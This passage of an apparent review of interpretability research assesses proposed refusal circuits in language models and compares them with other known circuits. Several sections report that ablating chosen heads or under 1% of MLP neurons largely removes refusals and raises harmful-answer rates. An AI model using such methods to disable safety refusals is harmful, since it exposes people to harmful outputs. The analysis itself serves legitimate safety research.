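|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | L17.H17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | L13.H7 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | L13.H2 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

Phi-4-mini's numbers are more balanced than Qwen's, but removing the gate raised the contribution of L16.H13, a later head that Frank elsewhere names as the model's top amplifier. Self-repair could explain the rise, or L16.H13 may not depend on the gate in the way the circuit requires.

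Phi-4-mini is also where Frank tested most thoroughly whether these heads affect what the model writes. People who did not know which heads had been removed read 33 replies to harmful requests under each of six conditions:

| Heads removed | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate, L13.H7 | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 of 33 |
| Ten top heads from several layers | 8 of 33 |
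| A mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

Removing the gate alone had no detectable effect. This is a serious problem for a literal reading of "gate", because removing a part that decides whether refusal starts should stop refusals. Frank accepts this and describes the gate as a trigger that works within a distributed cascade and does not control the reply by itself.

The large drops after removing ten or 26 heads are much better evidence that attention heads contribute to refusal in this model. An earlier automated test of the 26-head group found a smaller drop, from 30 refusals in 30 replies to 18. However, none of the conditions removed a random group of heads of the same size, so it is hard to know how much of the drop is specific to the chosen heads. The judges also recorded only whether a reply was a refusal, so a confused reply could count as a success for the intervention.

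In Gemma, removing all the selected groups together lowered refusals from 30 to 29 out of 30, although its gate had the highest necessity of the three in the internal tests. In Qwen, Frank changed refusals by adding or subtracting a direction at the layer where the sensitivity signal forms. This steering doesn't test L17.H17 or the amplifiers.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) suggests one reason an internal effect may not reach the reply. It studies a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Adding a harmfulness direction at layer 10 raised the log probability of refusal words by 1.7 nats at that layer, but the gain faded within about two layers and was gone at the output. When the researchers added the direction again for every token the model generated, they recovered 65 per cent of the refusal behaviour. The effect was 16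 times as strong on malicious requests as on benign ones. They conclude that the model carries out a refusal as it writes the reply. If other models work this way, researchers who measure only the first word could reject a part that matters, or accept one that has little effect on the full reply.

### Twelve models, four sizes and three generations

Frank screened nine more models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but did not run the knockout on them. In each model, the interchange test identified a head with positive necessity, ranging from 1.0 per cent in Mistral 7B to 4.7 per cent in GLM-Z1 9B. Including the three models studied in detail, the range is 1.0 to 8.4 per cent.

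In Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 72B, the selected head is in the last layer, so it has no later heads to trigger and can't be a gate in the same sense as L17.H17. Which head is selected also depends on the data and the method. In Llama 3.2, the top candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when the number of prompt pairs rose from 16 to 120. In Llama 3.3 70B, two ways of choosing candidates led to heads 51 layers apart.

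Four pairs of models from the same family allow a rough comparison by size. The last column gives the largest effect of any single head in the directional ablation:

| Family and size | Depth of interchange candidate | Necessity | Largest ablation effect (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | 50% to 90% | 8.4% to 1.9% | 1.015 to 0.129 |
| Qwen3, 8B to 32B | 47% to 88% | 1.1% to 3.2% | 0.137 to 0.105 |
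| Phi-4, 3.8B to 14B | 33% to 79% | 3.4% to 2.6% | 1.422 to 0.083 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | 89% to 99% | 2.4% to 1.3% | 0.906 to 0.016 |

In every pair, the ablation effect was smaller in the larger model and the selected head was closer to the output. Larger models may spread the computation across more heads, which would reduce the effect of any single one. But the ablation acts only along the direction Frank chose for each model, and that direction may fit larger models less well. Necessity fell in three families and rose in Qwen3, so it shows no consistent trend.

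The behaviour also changed between generations of Qwen. In a test with 24 prompts, Qwen2.5 7B refused 4 per cent of the political questions, Qwen3-8B refused 33 per cent, and two Qwen3.5 models refused none. An automated rating of how far the answers steered the reader rose from 2.62 to the maximum of 5 over the same generations. The newest models apparently gave slanted answers instead of refusing. The direct attribution of the top head also peaked in Qwen3-8B and fell sharply in Qwen3.5, so a description of the circuit in Qwen3-8B may not apply to its successors.

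Frank also reports that the gate has much less effect on encoded requests, so the proposed circuit applies mainly to plainly worded ones.

A single author did all of this work, funded it privately, and has published the code and data. The website of ICML, a machine learning conference, lists *How Alignment Routes* with an older abstract, which claims that the gate is "causally necessary" and that the same pattern appears in all twelve models. The latest text calls the heads in the nine additional models candidates and says that the screens do not establish a shared mechanism. These weaker claims fit the evidence much better. The ICML listing is weak evidence of peer review because the site also covers workshops. Nobody seems to have replicated the result independently.

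### A refusal circuit made of neurons

In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) leave the attention heads intact and look for refusal in the MLP layers. Base models already refuse some harmful requests, so the researchers also ask whether a weak refusal circuit exists before safety training begins.

Their method is a learned mask. Each MLP layer in these models has three weight matrices, and the mask has an on-off switch for every row of each matrix. The researchers call such a row a neuron. They train the switches to minimise:

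total loss = refusal loss of the selected neurons + compliance loss of the remaining neurons + size penalty

The training data consisted of 100 harmful requests, each with one refusal and one harmful answer. The refusal loss is high when the model assigns low probability to the refusal while running with only the selected neurons. The compliance loss is high when the model assigns low probability to the harmful answer while running with only the remaining neurons. Training therefore pushes all the refusing into the selected neurons and all the complying into the rest.

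The selected neurons made up 0.74 to 0.80 per cent of each network. On harmful requests from a different dataset, the intact models refused between 16 and 48 per cent of the time. With only the selected neurons switched on, the models refused every request, and with only the remaining neurons they refused none. (The appendix describes this as a test on 50 prompts, which doesn't match the reported rates, since 48.04 per cent of 50 is not a whole number.)

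The researchers then removed the circuit on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and compared the result with removing the same number of random neurons from each matrix:

| Model | Refusals: intact | Refusals: circuit removed | Refusals: random neurons removed | Harmful answers: intact | Harmful answers: circuit removed | Harmful answers: random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
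| Llama 3 8B | 55% | 0% | 38% | 48% | 91% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 1% | 23% | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 1% | 42% | 42% | 88% | 35% |

The selected neurons clearly matter more than random ones. Refusal can also be fragile, as in the Qwen row, where removing under 1 per cent of the neurons at random nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. The comparison used only one random set for each model, so it doesn't show how much that effect varies.

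Yu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Mistral because its base model did not follow the prompt format reliably, although they describe all three models as pretrained only. The evidence for a refusal circuit before post-training therefore comes from the other two models, Llama and Qwen.

### Whether the mask finds a circuit or makes one

Llama refused 48 per cent of the requests and its supposed refusal circuit refused 100 per cent, so the circuit is not faithful to the intact model. The gap arises because the training objective rewards refusals on every harmful request, even when the intact model would not have refused.

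Llama 3 8B has about a million of these switches, which gives a mask a lot of freedom to meet such an objective. Choosing which switches to leave on can give the network a behaviour it doesn't normally have, as in the nonsense task with men's and women's names. The perfect separation between the selected and remaining neurons is therefore less impressive than it looks, since training selected for both halves of the result. The separation carried over to a new dataset, but this shows only that the mask is not specific to the 100 requests.

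Yu and colleagues measure refusals of harmless requests only in complete models after further training. The most useful missing test is to run the isolated circuit on such requests. All the examples used to train the mask were harmful, so a circuit that answered everything with "I can't help with that" would do very well on the refusal part of the objective. With more than 99 per cent of the MLP neurons off, it is hard to see how the model could still explain photosynthesis or write a poem. If it refused those requests too, the mask would have isolated the means of producing refusal words, but not the step that determines when to use them.

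Independent searches of the same model also found different circuits. Their average overlap was 0.26, measured as the number of neurons two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. At that overlap, two circuits of 10,000 neurons each would share about 4,100. Random sets of this size would have an overlap of only about 0.005, so the searches do tend to find some of the same neurons. Yu and colleagues infer that the model contains several redundant refusal circuits. But, as with the circuits for copying repeated sequences, the searches may instead have found a shared core and filled the rest of the mask with neurons that happened to help.

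The researchers trained Llama to refuse and searched for the refusal circuit again at each saved checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's mask. The overlap between circuits from consecutive checkpoints fell from 98 to 78 per cent over 20 checkpoints, which they describe as gradual drift. The search method could also affect this overlap, because starting from the old mask keeps the new one similar to it, and training the mask further could change it even if the model stayed the same. Repeating the search on an unchanged checkpoint would show how much the mask changes when the model does not.

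The best independent support comes from another experiment, in which Yu and colleagues trained the models to refuse while allowing only the selected neurons to change. Over four runs per model, average rates of harmful answers fell to between 5 and 11 per cent, compared with 13 to 20 per cent when the same number of random neurons could change. This suggests that changing the selected neurons is an effective way to strengthen refusal. However, a mask trained to produce refusals would tend to select such neurons even if the model seldom used them to refuse. The masks for Qwen and Mistral also differed from those in the removal test (3,594 neurons instead of 9,972 in Qwen), so the two results do not support the same circuit.

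### Heads that suppress refusal

A model can also fail to refuse because some of its components suppress refusal. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for such components in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a linear probe to predict from the residual stream whether a model would refuse, and applied it at each token of the reasoning.

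In several models that often gave harmful answers, the probe's refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off near the score of safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, which belong to a fixed template that closes the reasoning. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

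To find the cause, Yin and colleagues took each attention head's output at the drop and applied the probe's weights to it:

head's score = w · (head's output) + b

Here w and b are the probe's weights and offset. This is direct attribution to the probe's score instead of to a refusal word. Most heads had little effect, but a few in deeper layers, which the researchers call refusal suppression heads, strongly lowered the score. Removing 3 per cent of the heads, about 31 in a model with 1,024, lowered the rate of harmful answers to below 10 per cent. Two of the models had started at 31 to 32 per cent on one benchmark, and at 19 and 38 per cent on another.

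So these heads affect what the models write, which the gate in Phi-4-mini did not do on its own. The interpretation of the probe is less certain. Its refusal examples came from a set of harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so it could score well by detecting harm. The high score during the reasoning might then reflect the model recognising danger rather than intending to refuse. Yin and colleagues also count a reply as a refusal whenever a safety classifier does not flag it as harmful, so incoherent text would count too. They limited how many heads they removed when generating text because removing many can make a model's output collapse.

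Their ablation tests used only harmful requests. Heads that suppress refusal might be useful on harmless ones, for example by stopping the model from refusing to explain how to kill a computer process. Removing them could make the model safer on the benchmark but worse for ordinary users. The researchers acknowledge that the same heads may serve other tasks, that self-repair limits what ablation can show, and that they did not study the MLP layers.

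Other studies also find parts that oppose refusal. Frank reports a group of heads whose contributions oppose those of the gate's group, and *Decided Upstream, Written Late* describes a component that holds back refusal. An account of when a model refuses would have to include both these parts and those that promote refusal. None of the candidate circuits below both includes the two kinds of parts and traces the connections from the harmful words to the reply.

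| Candidate | Parts | Tests passed | Tests failed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal heads in Llama 2 Chat | 6 attention heads | patching causes refusal at double strength | removal of the heads; connections to later parts |
| Safety heads in Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna | single heads and groups of heads | removal makes the model less safe but hardly less helpful | order of the heads; dependence of later parts on them |
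| Heads on the shared refusal direction | 5 heads in each of three models | removal and patching change the shared signal more than with random heads | a complete causal circuit |
| Gate and amplifiers in Qwen3-8B | 1 gate and 6 later heads | small effects in both directions of the interchange test; 5 of 6 later heads fall after knockout | effect on replies; control for subject matter; interchange on the other 1,142 heads; MLP features |
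| Gate and later heads in Phi-4-mini | 1 gate and groups of up to 26 heads | removing 10 heads cuts refusals from 33 to 8 | removing the gate alone has no detectable effect; comparison with random groups |
| Neuron masks in Llama, Qwen and Mistral | under 1% of the network | removal nearly ends refusals; the circuit alone refuses harmful requests | does not match the intact model's refusal rate; low overlap between searches; harmless requests |
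| Refusal suppression heads in reasoning models | about 3% of attention heads | removal lowers the rate of harmful answers | harmless requests; MLP layers; connections to later parts |

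## Refusal compared with other documented circuits

Every proposed refusal circuit has failed at least one important test or has never been put through it. Most circuits for other behaviours have gaps too, so to judge refusal fairly we have to compare it with them. Besides induction and indirect object identification, researchers have described circuits for comparing years, recalling facts, adding numbers, planning rhymes, breaking lines and telling people from things.

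### Comparing years and recalling facts

GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien traced this behaviour with path patching. Many completions are correct, so they measured the total probability of the years above 32 minus the total for the rest. If the model gives 0.85 to later years and 0.05 to earlier ones, the score is 0.80.

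Attention heads in the middle layers attend to "32" and copy information about it to the last position. MLP layers near the end of the network read that information and raise the probability of larger numbers. In the main test, the circuit kept almost 90 per cent of the full model's score when everything else was corrupted, though later tests showed that many of its edges were unnecessary.

Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete with "Apple". They found three steps:

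1. At the last token of the subject, early MLP layers add information about Beats Music to the residual stream.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the last position extract "Apple" from the enriched subject.

To test the order, the researchers blocked attention from the last position to chosen words over a few neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the relation words impaired predictions in earlier layers than blocking attention to the subject did, which is consistent with the proposed order. The account describes stages but doesn't list the heads that recall a particular fact. In that respect, it resembles the layer-by-layer work on refusal.

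### Modular addition in a one-layer model

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They worked out its algorithm from the weights and activations.

The model treats numbers as angles. It represents each input *a* by cos(wa) and sin(wa) for a few frequencies *w*. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs through the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The output weights then score every possible answer *c*:

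logit of c ≈ Σ strength of w × cos(w(a + b − c))

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. A smaller example shows why the model needs several frequencies. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 8 gives 3. With a step of 30 degrees per hour, the right answer, 3, scores cos 360° = 1, but the wrong answer 4 scores almost as high, at cos 330° = 0.87. A second frequency of 150 degrees per hour gives 3 another score of 1 but gives 4 a score of −0.87. The total is then 2 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one.

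The trained model relied on five frequencies. Removing them from the output destroyed its performance, while removing all the others did no harm. This is one of the most complete explanations of any trained transformer, but the model does only this one task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) showed that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can lead it to learn a different algorithm, even when the training data is the same.

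### Addition and rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the sum 36+59, the attribution graph showed that the model works out the rough size and the last digit of the answer separately, a method quite unlike the clock. On one path, features for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described carrying the one, as schools teach it, but the graph for that longer conversation contained the same two paths.

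The last-digit feature also fires in text that contains no explicit sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 + 1959, since the journal's first volume appeared in 1960. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is the best evidence for the last-digit path, since the researchers identified the feature on plain sums and it had the expected effect in an academic reference.

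In the rhyme-planning experiment, Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, rather than only once the model neared the end of the line and needed a rhyme. These features affected both the last word and earlier ones, such as "like", which prepares the comparison.

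Steering these features changed the last word only when the researchers did it at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time, usually rewriting the rest of the line to fit. The mechanism may not be general, because they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. This could mean that Haiku doesn't always plan or that the transcoder lacks some of the features.

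### Counting characters to break a line

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to start a new line when the next word won't fit. The input doesn't state the width or the number of characters in each token. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Haiku predicts these line breaks. In their main example, the lines are 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word needs 10, so the model predicts a line break.

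Heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters in the current line from the number and length of the tokens since the last line break. Some of these heads, along with others, measure the width of earlier lines. "Boundary heads" then compare the two to estimate how many characters remain. Near the end of the network, features combine this estimate with the length of the planned next word and promote a line break if the word is too long to fit.

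Haiku compares the count with the width by storing each along a curve that winds through several dimensions. A boundary head's QK circuit rotates one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. If the model stored the count and the width as two plain numbers, an attention head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without showing when the two were close.

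In a made-up two-dimensional version, each character adds 6 degrees, and the head rotates the counts forward by 48 degrees, or 8 characters. With a line width of 50, a count of 42 lines up exactly and scores cos 0° = 1. A count of 20 is 132 degrees off and scores −0.67. The head therefore attends strongly to the earlier line break only when the current line is nearly full. Haiku uses several such heads with different offsets, because one alone would produce similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

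When the researchers changed the count in the model's activations, its prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Studying the counting heads on other text suggested a better test. Some of these heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. If the account is right, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should disrupt the count, and it did. The researchers also tried 180 two-character strings at the same places. Most had only a moderate effect on the probability of a line break, which was 0.79 without them. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

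Anthropic's researchers did not work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens. Attempts to repeat the work elsewhere have had mixed results. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeated part of the analysis on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and disputes part of Anthropic's demonstration. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, another informal test, found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

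### People and things in four models

"The victim was examined by the" calls for a person, such as a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" is more likely to continue with a thing. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) looked for the circuit behind this distinction in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. They measured the average logit of over 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things. The models got both prompts in a pair right 45 to 50 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing, and the researchers studied only the pairs answered correctly.

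Using EAP-IG, Punzo and colleagues found circuits that reached a faithfulness of 85 per cent. The circuit in Qwen needed 1.74 per cent of the model's edges, and those in the other models needed 7 to 13 per cent. The difference between the verbs is visible at the start of the network. The first MLP layer seems to prepare this information, later MLP layers turn it into a preference for people or things, and attention heads mostly move it between positions. Punzo and colleagues call this interpretation preliminary.

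Removing only the 20 highest-ranked edges lowered faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model, while removing other sets of 20 lowered it far less. This shows that the edges are necessary, but it may be weak evidence about animacy. The two prompts differ only in the verb, and one of the highest-ranked edges carries the input into the first MLP layer. Removing that edge cuts the route by which the verb enters the model, which would disrupt almost anything that depends on the verb.

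The transfer tests are more informative. The researchers took each circuit and changed the sentences, the possible answers (from ordinary nouns to names), or both. Each cell gives the accuracy of the full model, then that of the circuit:

| Model | New sentences | Names as answers | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 85%, 95% | 100%, 69% | 86%, 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89%, 91% | 100%, 89% | 94%, 17% |
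| Gemma 3 4B | 92%, 70% | 100%, 83% | 84%, 47% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 84%, 33% | 100%, 79% | 94%, 52% |

When both changed, the circuits mostly failed, although the full models still did well. The circuit for choosing between "doctor" and "storm" is therefore only part of how these models handle animacy. Searching again with names as answers produced new circuits. These and the originals shared roughly 40 to 70 per cent of their combined edges.

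### The circuits side by side

| Task | Units | Size | Output measured | Tests passed | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | attention heads | at least two heads in different layers | the next token in a repeated sequence | simple attention rules recover most of the heads' effect in a small model | similar heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters |
| Indirect objects (GPT-2 small) | attention heads | 26 heads | logit difference between two names | 87% of the model's logit difference; predicted a mistake | GPT-2 medium and five Pythia models |
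| Later years (GPT-2 small) | attention heads and MLP layers | 68 edges in ACDC's version | probability of later minus earlier years | almost 90% of the model's score | some of the same types of head in Pythia |
| Factual recall (GPT-2 XL, GPT-J) | groups of layers | no fixed set of heads | probability of the correct fact | blocking attention has the predicted effect at different depths | two models in the same study |
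| Modular addition (one-layer model) | frequencies | 5 frequencies | logits of all 113 answers | only the 5 frequencies matter | other small networks, some with a different algorithm |
| Two-digit addition (Haiku) | learned features | a few groups of features per sum | one number | swapping a feature changes the last digit as predicted | other contexts in the same model |
| Rhyme planning (Haiku) | learned features | a few groups of features per poem | last word of a line | injected words end the line in 70% of poems | a related edit in Claude Opus 4.6 |
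| Line breaks (Haiku) | features and attention heads | 11 counting heads in two layers, plus later parts | probability of a line break | predicted that "@@" would disrupt the count | mixed results in open models |
| Animacy (four models) | edges | 1.74% to about 13% of edges | average logits of two sets of nouns | 85% faithfulness; necessary core of 20 edges | separate searches in four models; uneven transfer |
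| Refusal (several models) | heads, neurons, features or layers | from 6 heads to about 10,000 neurons | refusal words, a control answer's probability or the whole reply | removing some groups of parts sharply reduces refusals | similar order of heads in three models; no known independent replication |

The sizes in the table don't show which circuit is simplest, because they count different units (edges, heads or features) and researchers stopped their searches at different levels of faithfulness. The other columns allow a better comparison.

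### One token or a whole reply

Most of these circuits end in a choice of token at a single position, where researchers know which token is right or can at least sort the possible tokens into two groups. The animacy measure most resembles the lists of refusal words, since both compare two sets of tokens. But "I" doesn't always begin a refusal, so it is harder to classify than "doctor", which always names a person.

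Rhyme planning shows that circuit analysis can handle longer text. The planned word affects a whole line, but its effect is easy to test by checking how the line ends. There is no equivalent place to check for a refusal, because it doesn't have to appear at a fixed point in the response.

Frank measured how much this matters in Phi-4-mini. For 96 replies generated with attention heads removed, he compared the change in an internal signal with whether people judged the reply a refusal. The correlation was 0.43 across all conditions, but −0.09 (95 per cent interval −0.38 to 0.22) after he removed the average differences between conditions. The signal distinguished strong interventions from weak ones but did not clearly predict which individual replies would change. The second correlation is imprecise because three of the five conditions produced almost all refusals or almost none, but it is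 a good reason not to judge a refusal circuit by an internal measure alone.

### Pretraining and post-training

The circuits for induction, identifying indirect objects and predicting later years exist in models that have only had pretraining. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed four tasks through the pretraining of the Pythia models. In models of different sizes, the name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, around the time the models learned to choose the right name. Since all the models were trained on the same data, the researchers suggest that models learn common skills first, whatever their size.

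Line breaking probably also comes from pretraining. Code, emails and scanned articles contain many fixed-width lines, and Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can predict where those lines end. The evidence on two-digit addition and rhyme planning comes only from the finished Haiku model, so it doesn't show when those circuits developed.

Base models recognise many kinds of harm and refuse some requests, and post-training then strengthens the link between the two. Any model trained on ordinary prose has to learn that a repeated name is unlikely to be the recipient, but each developer decides which requests its model should decline and how. Refusal circuits may therefore vary more between models than the circuit for identifying indirect objects. Within refusal, the detectors of harm may be more alike across models than the later steps that turn detection into refusal, but nobody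 has tested this directly by comparing how well each stage transfers between models.

### How widely the computation is spread

Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had circuits with more parts on all four tasks, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9. A refusal circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters should then have more parts than one in GPT-2, even if both work the same way.

A more useful comparison is how much researchers have to remove before a behaviour stops. Removing 20 edges was enough for animacy, and a search of the remaining graph found no strong backup. Indirect object identification is harder to stop because its circuit has backup name movers. Refusal in Phi-4-mini seems similarly hard to stop, since removing the gate alone had no detectable effect.

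Punzo and colleagues suggest that the animacy circuits are large because the task combines word meanings, event plausibility, and expectations about who usually does what. Judging harm requires a similar mix. If their explanation is right, a small circuit found on plainly dangerous requests will probably include only part of what the model uses on harder ones.

### Persistence across models and training

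Individual heads can lose their role while the algorithm stays the same. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The model could still solve the indirect object task because other heads took over. Tigges and colleagues used path patching at many points in training to measure how much each step of the circuit relied on the expected heads. After the circuit formed, the scores stayed fairly stable and were generally above 50 per cent, where 100 would mean that only those heads mattered.

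Tigges and colleagues found that the algorithm was also similar, though not identical, across Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest model they tested this way had no duplicate token heads in its circuit. In GPT-2 small, some late heads lower the correct name's logit, but the corresponding heads in Pythia help by lowering the wrong name's logit. The Pythia models all share one design and one set of training data, and Tigges and colleagues did not study post-training.

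In Frank's comparison across generations of Qwen, the top head's contribution to refusal fell sharply in Qwen3.5, which seems to conflict with the findings of Tigges and colleagues. But they followed a model that continued to perform the same task, whereas Qwen3.5 no longer refused the political questions, so a change in the circuit is to be expected. Frank also did not repeat the knockout test on the newer models.

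The gate is a closer parallel, since it was found in a different place in each of three models from different companies. This could be the same pattern as in Pythia, where the algorithm stays the same even though the heads change, but there is much less evidence for it. A proper test would measure the same connections at every checkpoint of one model's post-training, while its refusal behaviour stays constant.

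### Parts that serve several tasks

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 medium. The motivation is that if each task had its own circuit, a complete list of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model. One task is the indirect object task. In the other, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil.

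Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 belonged to both. In each circuit, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy the answer. In the middle step, the circuit for names uses inhibition heads to steer the late heads away from the wrong answer, while the circuit for colours uses "content gatherer" heads to steer them towards the right one. When the researchers stopped the last position from attending to the question through the content gatherer heads, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, about the same as guessing among three colours.

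GPT-2 medium initially chose the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to act as they do on the name task, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This result is much stronger evidence of reuse than overlap alone, because knowledge of one circuit allowed them to repair another.

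A model does not always reuse the same attention heads for different tasks. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for predicting a later year shares essentially no heads with the circuit for identifying indirect objects. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that researchers should not assume either that heads will be reused or that they won't in a new setting. In its own comparison, heads chosen on symbolic prompts also had an effect on prompts in ordinary language. Because both tasks ended in "yes" or "no", the paper cautions that the tasks might share a way of weighing evidence, or only a way of producing the answer.

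The same problem affects the evidence that different kinds of refusal share features and directions, since they all end with the model declining. An experiment like the one with colours would provide stronger evidence. Researchers would have to take a kind of request that the model handles badly, make the model's middle layers behave as they do on a kind it handles well, and predict which later parts of the model would change.

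### Detecting, moving and writing

Many of these circuits are similar in outline. Some part of the model detects something in the prompt, attention moves that information to where it is used, and later layers produce the answer. Refusal also fits this outline, with harm as the thing detected. This similarity is not enough to conclude that researchers have found a general plan for how language models work.

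Most of the pattern follows from how transformers are built. Only attention moves information between positions, so any circuit that depends on an earlier word has to detect that word, carry the result forward and change the logits. The circuits for predicting a later year and identifying an indirect object both fit this pattern but share almost no specific details.

The outline also leaves out what explains each behaviour, such as the angles in modular addition, the rotated curves that detect the end of a line, and the rhyme that the model selects before it starts the line. In the line-break circuit, the attention heads do the comparison themselves, so moving information and computing with it aren't separate steps.

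The shared pattern is mostly a loose description, but more specific claims about the order of the steps can be findings if an experiment could have contradicted them. One such claim, that attention affects refusal mainly through later MLP layers, held up in three models but only weakly in Qwen3.5 9B. Another is that harm features drive refusal features.

Existing accounts of refusal lack detail about what the model computes between recognising harm and starting to decline, and about how it weighs signs of danger against signs that a request is harmless. The accounts of line breaking and indirect objects were specific enough for researchers to predict unusual mistakes. A comparable account of refusal should let researchers write a harmless request, predict which step will cause the model to refuse it, and then show that correcting that step makes the model answer.
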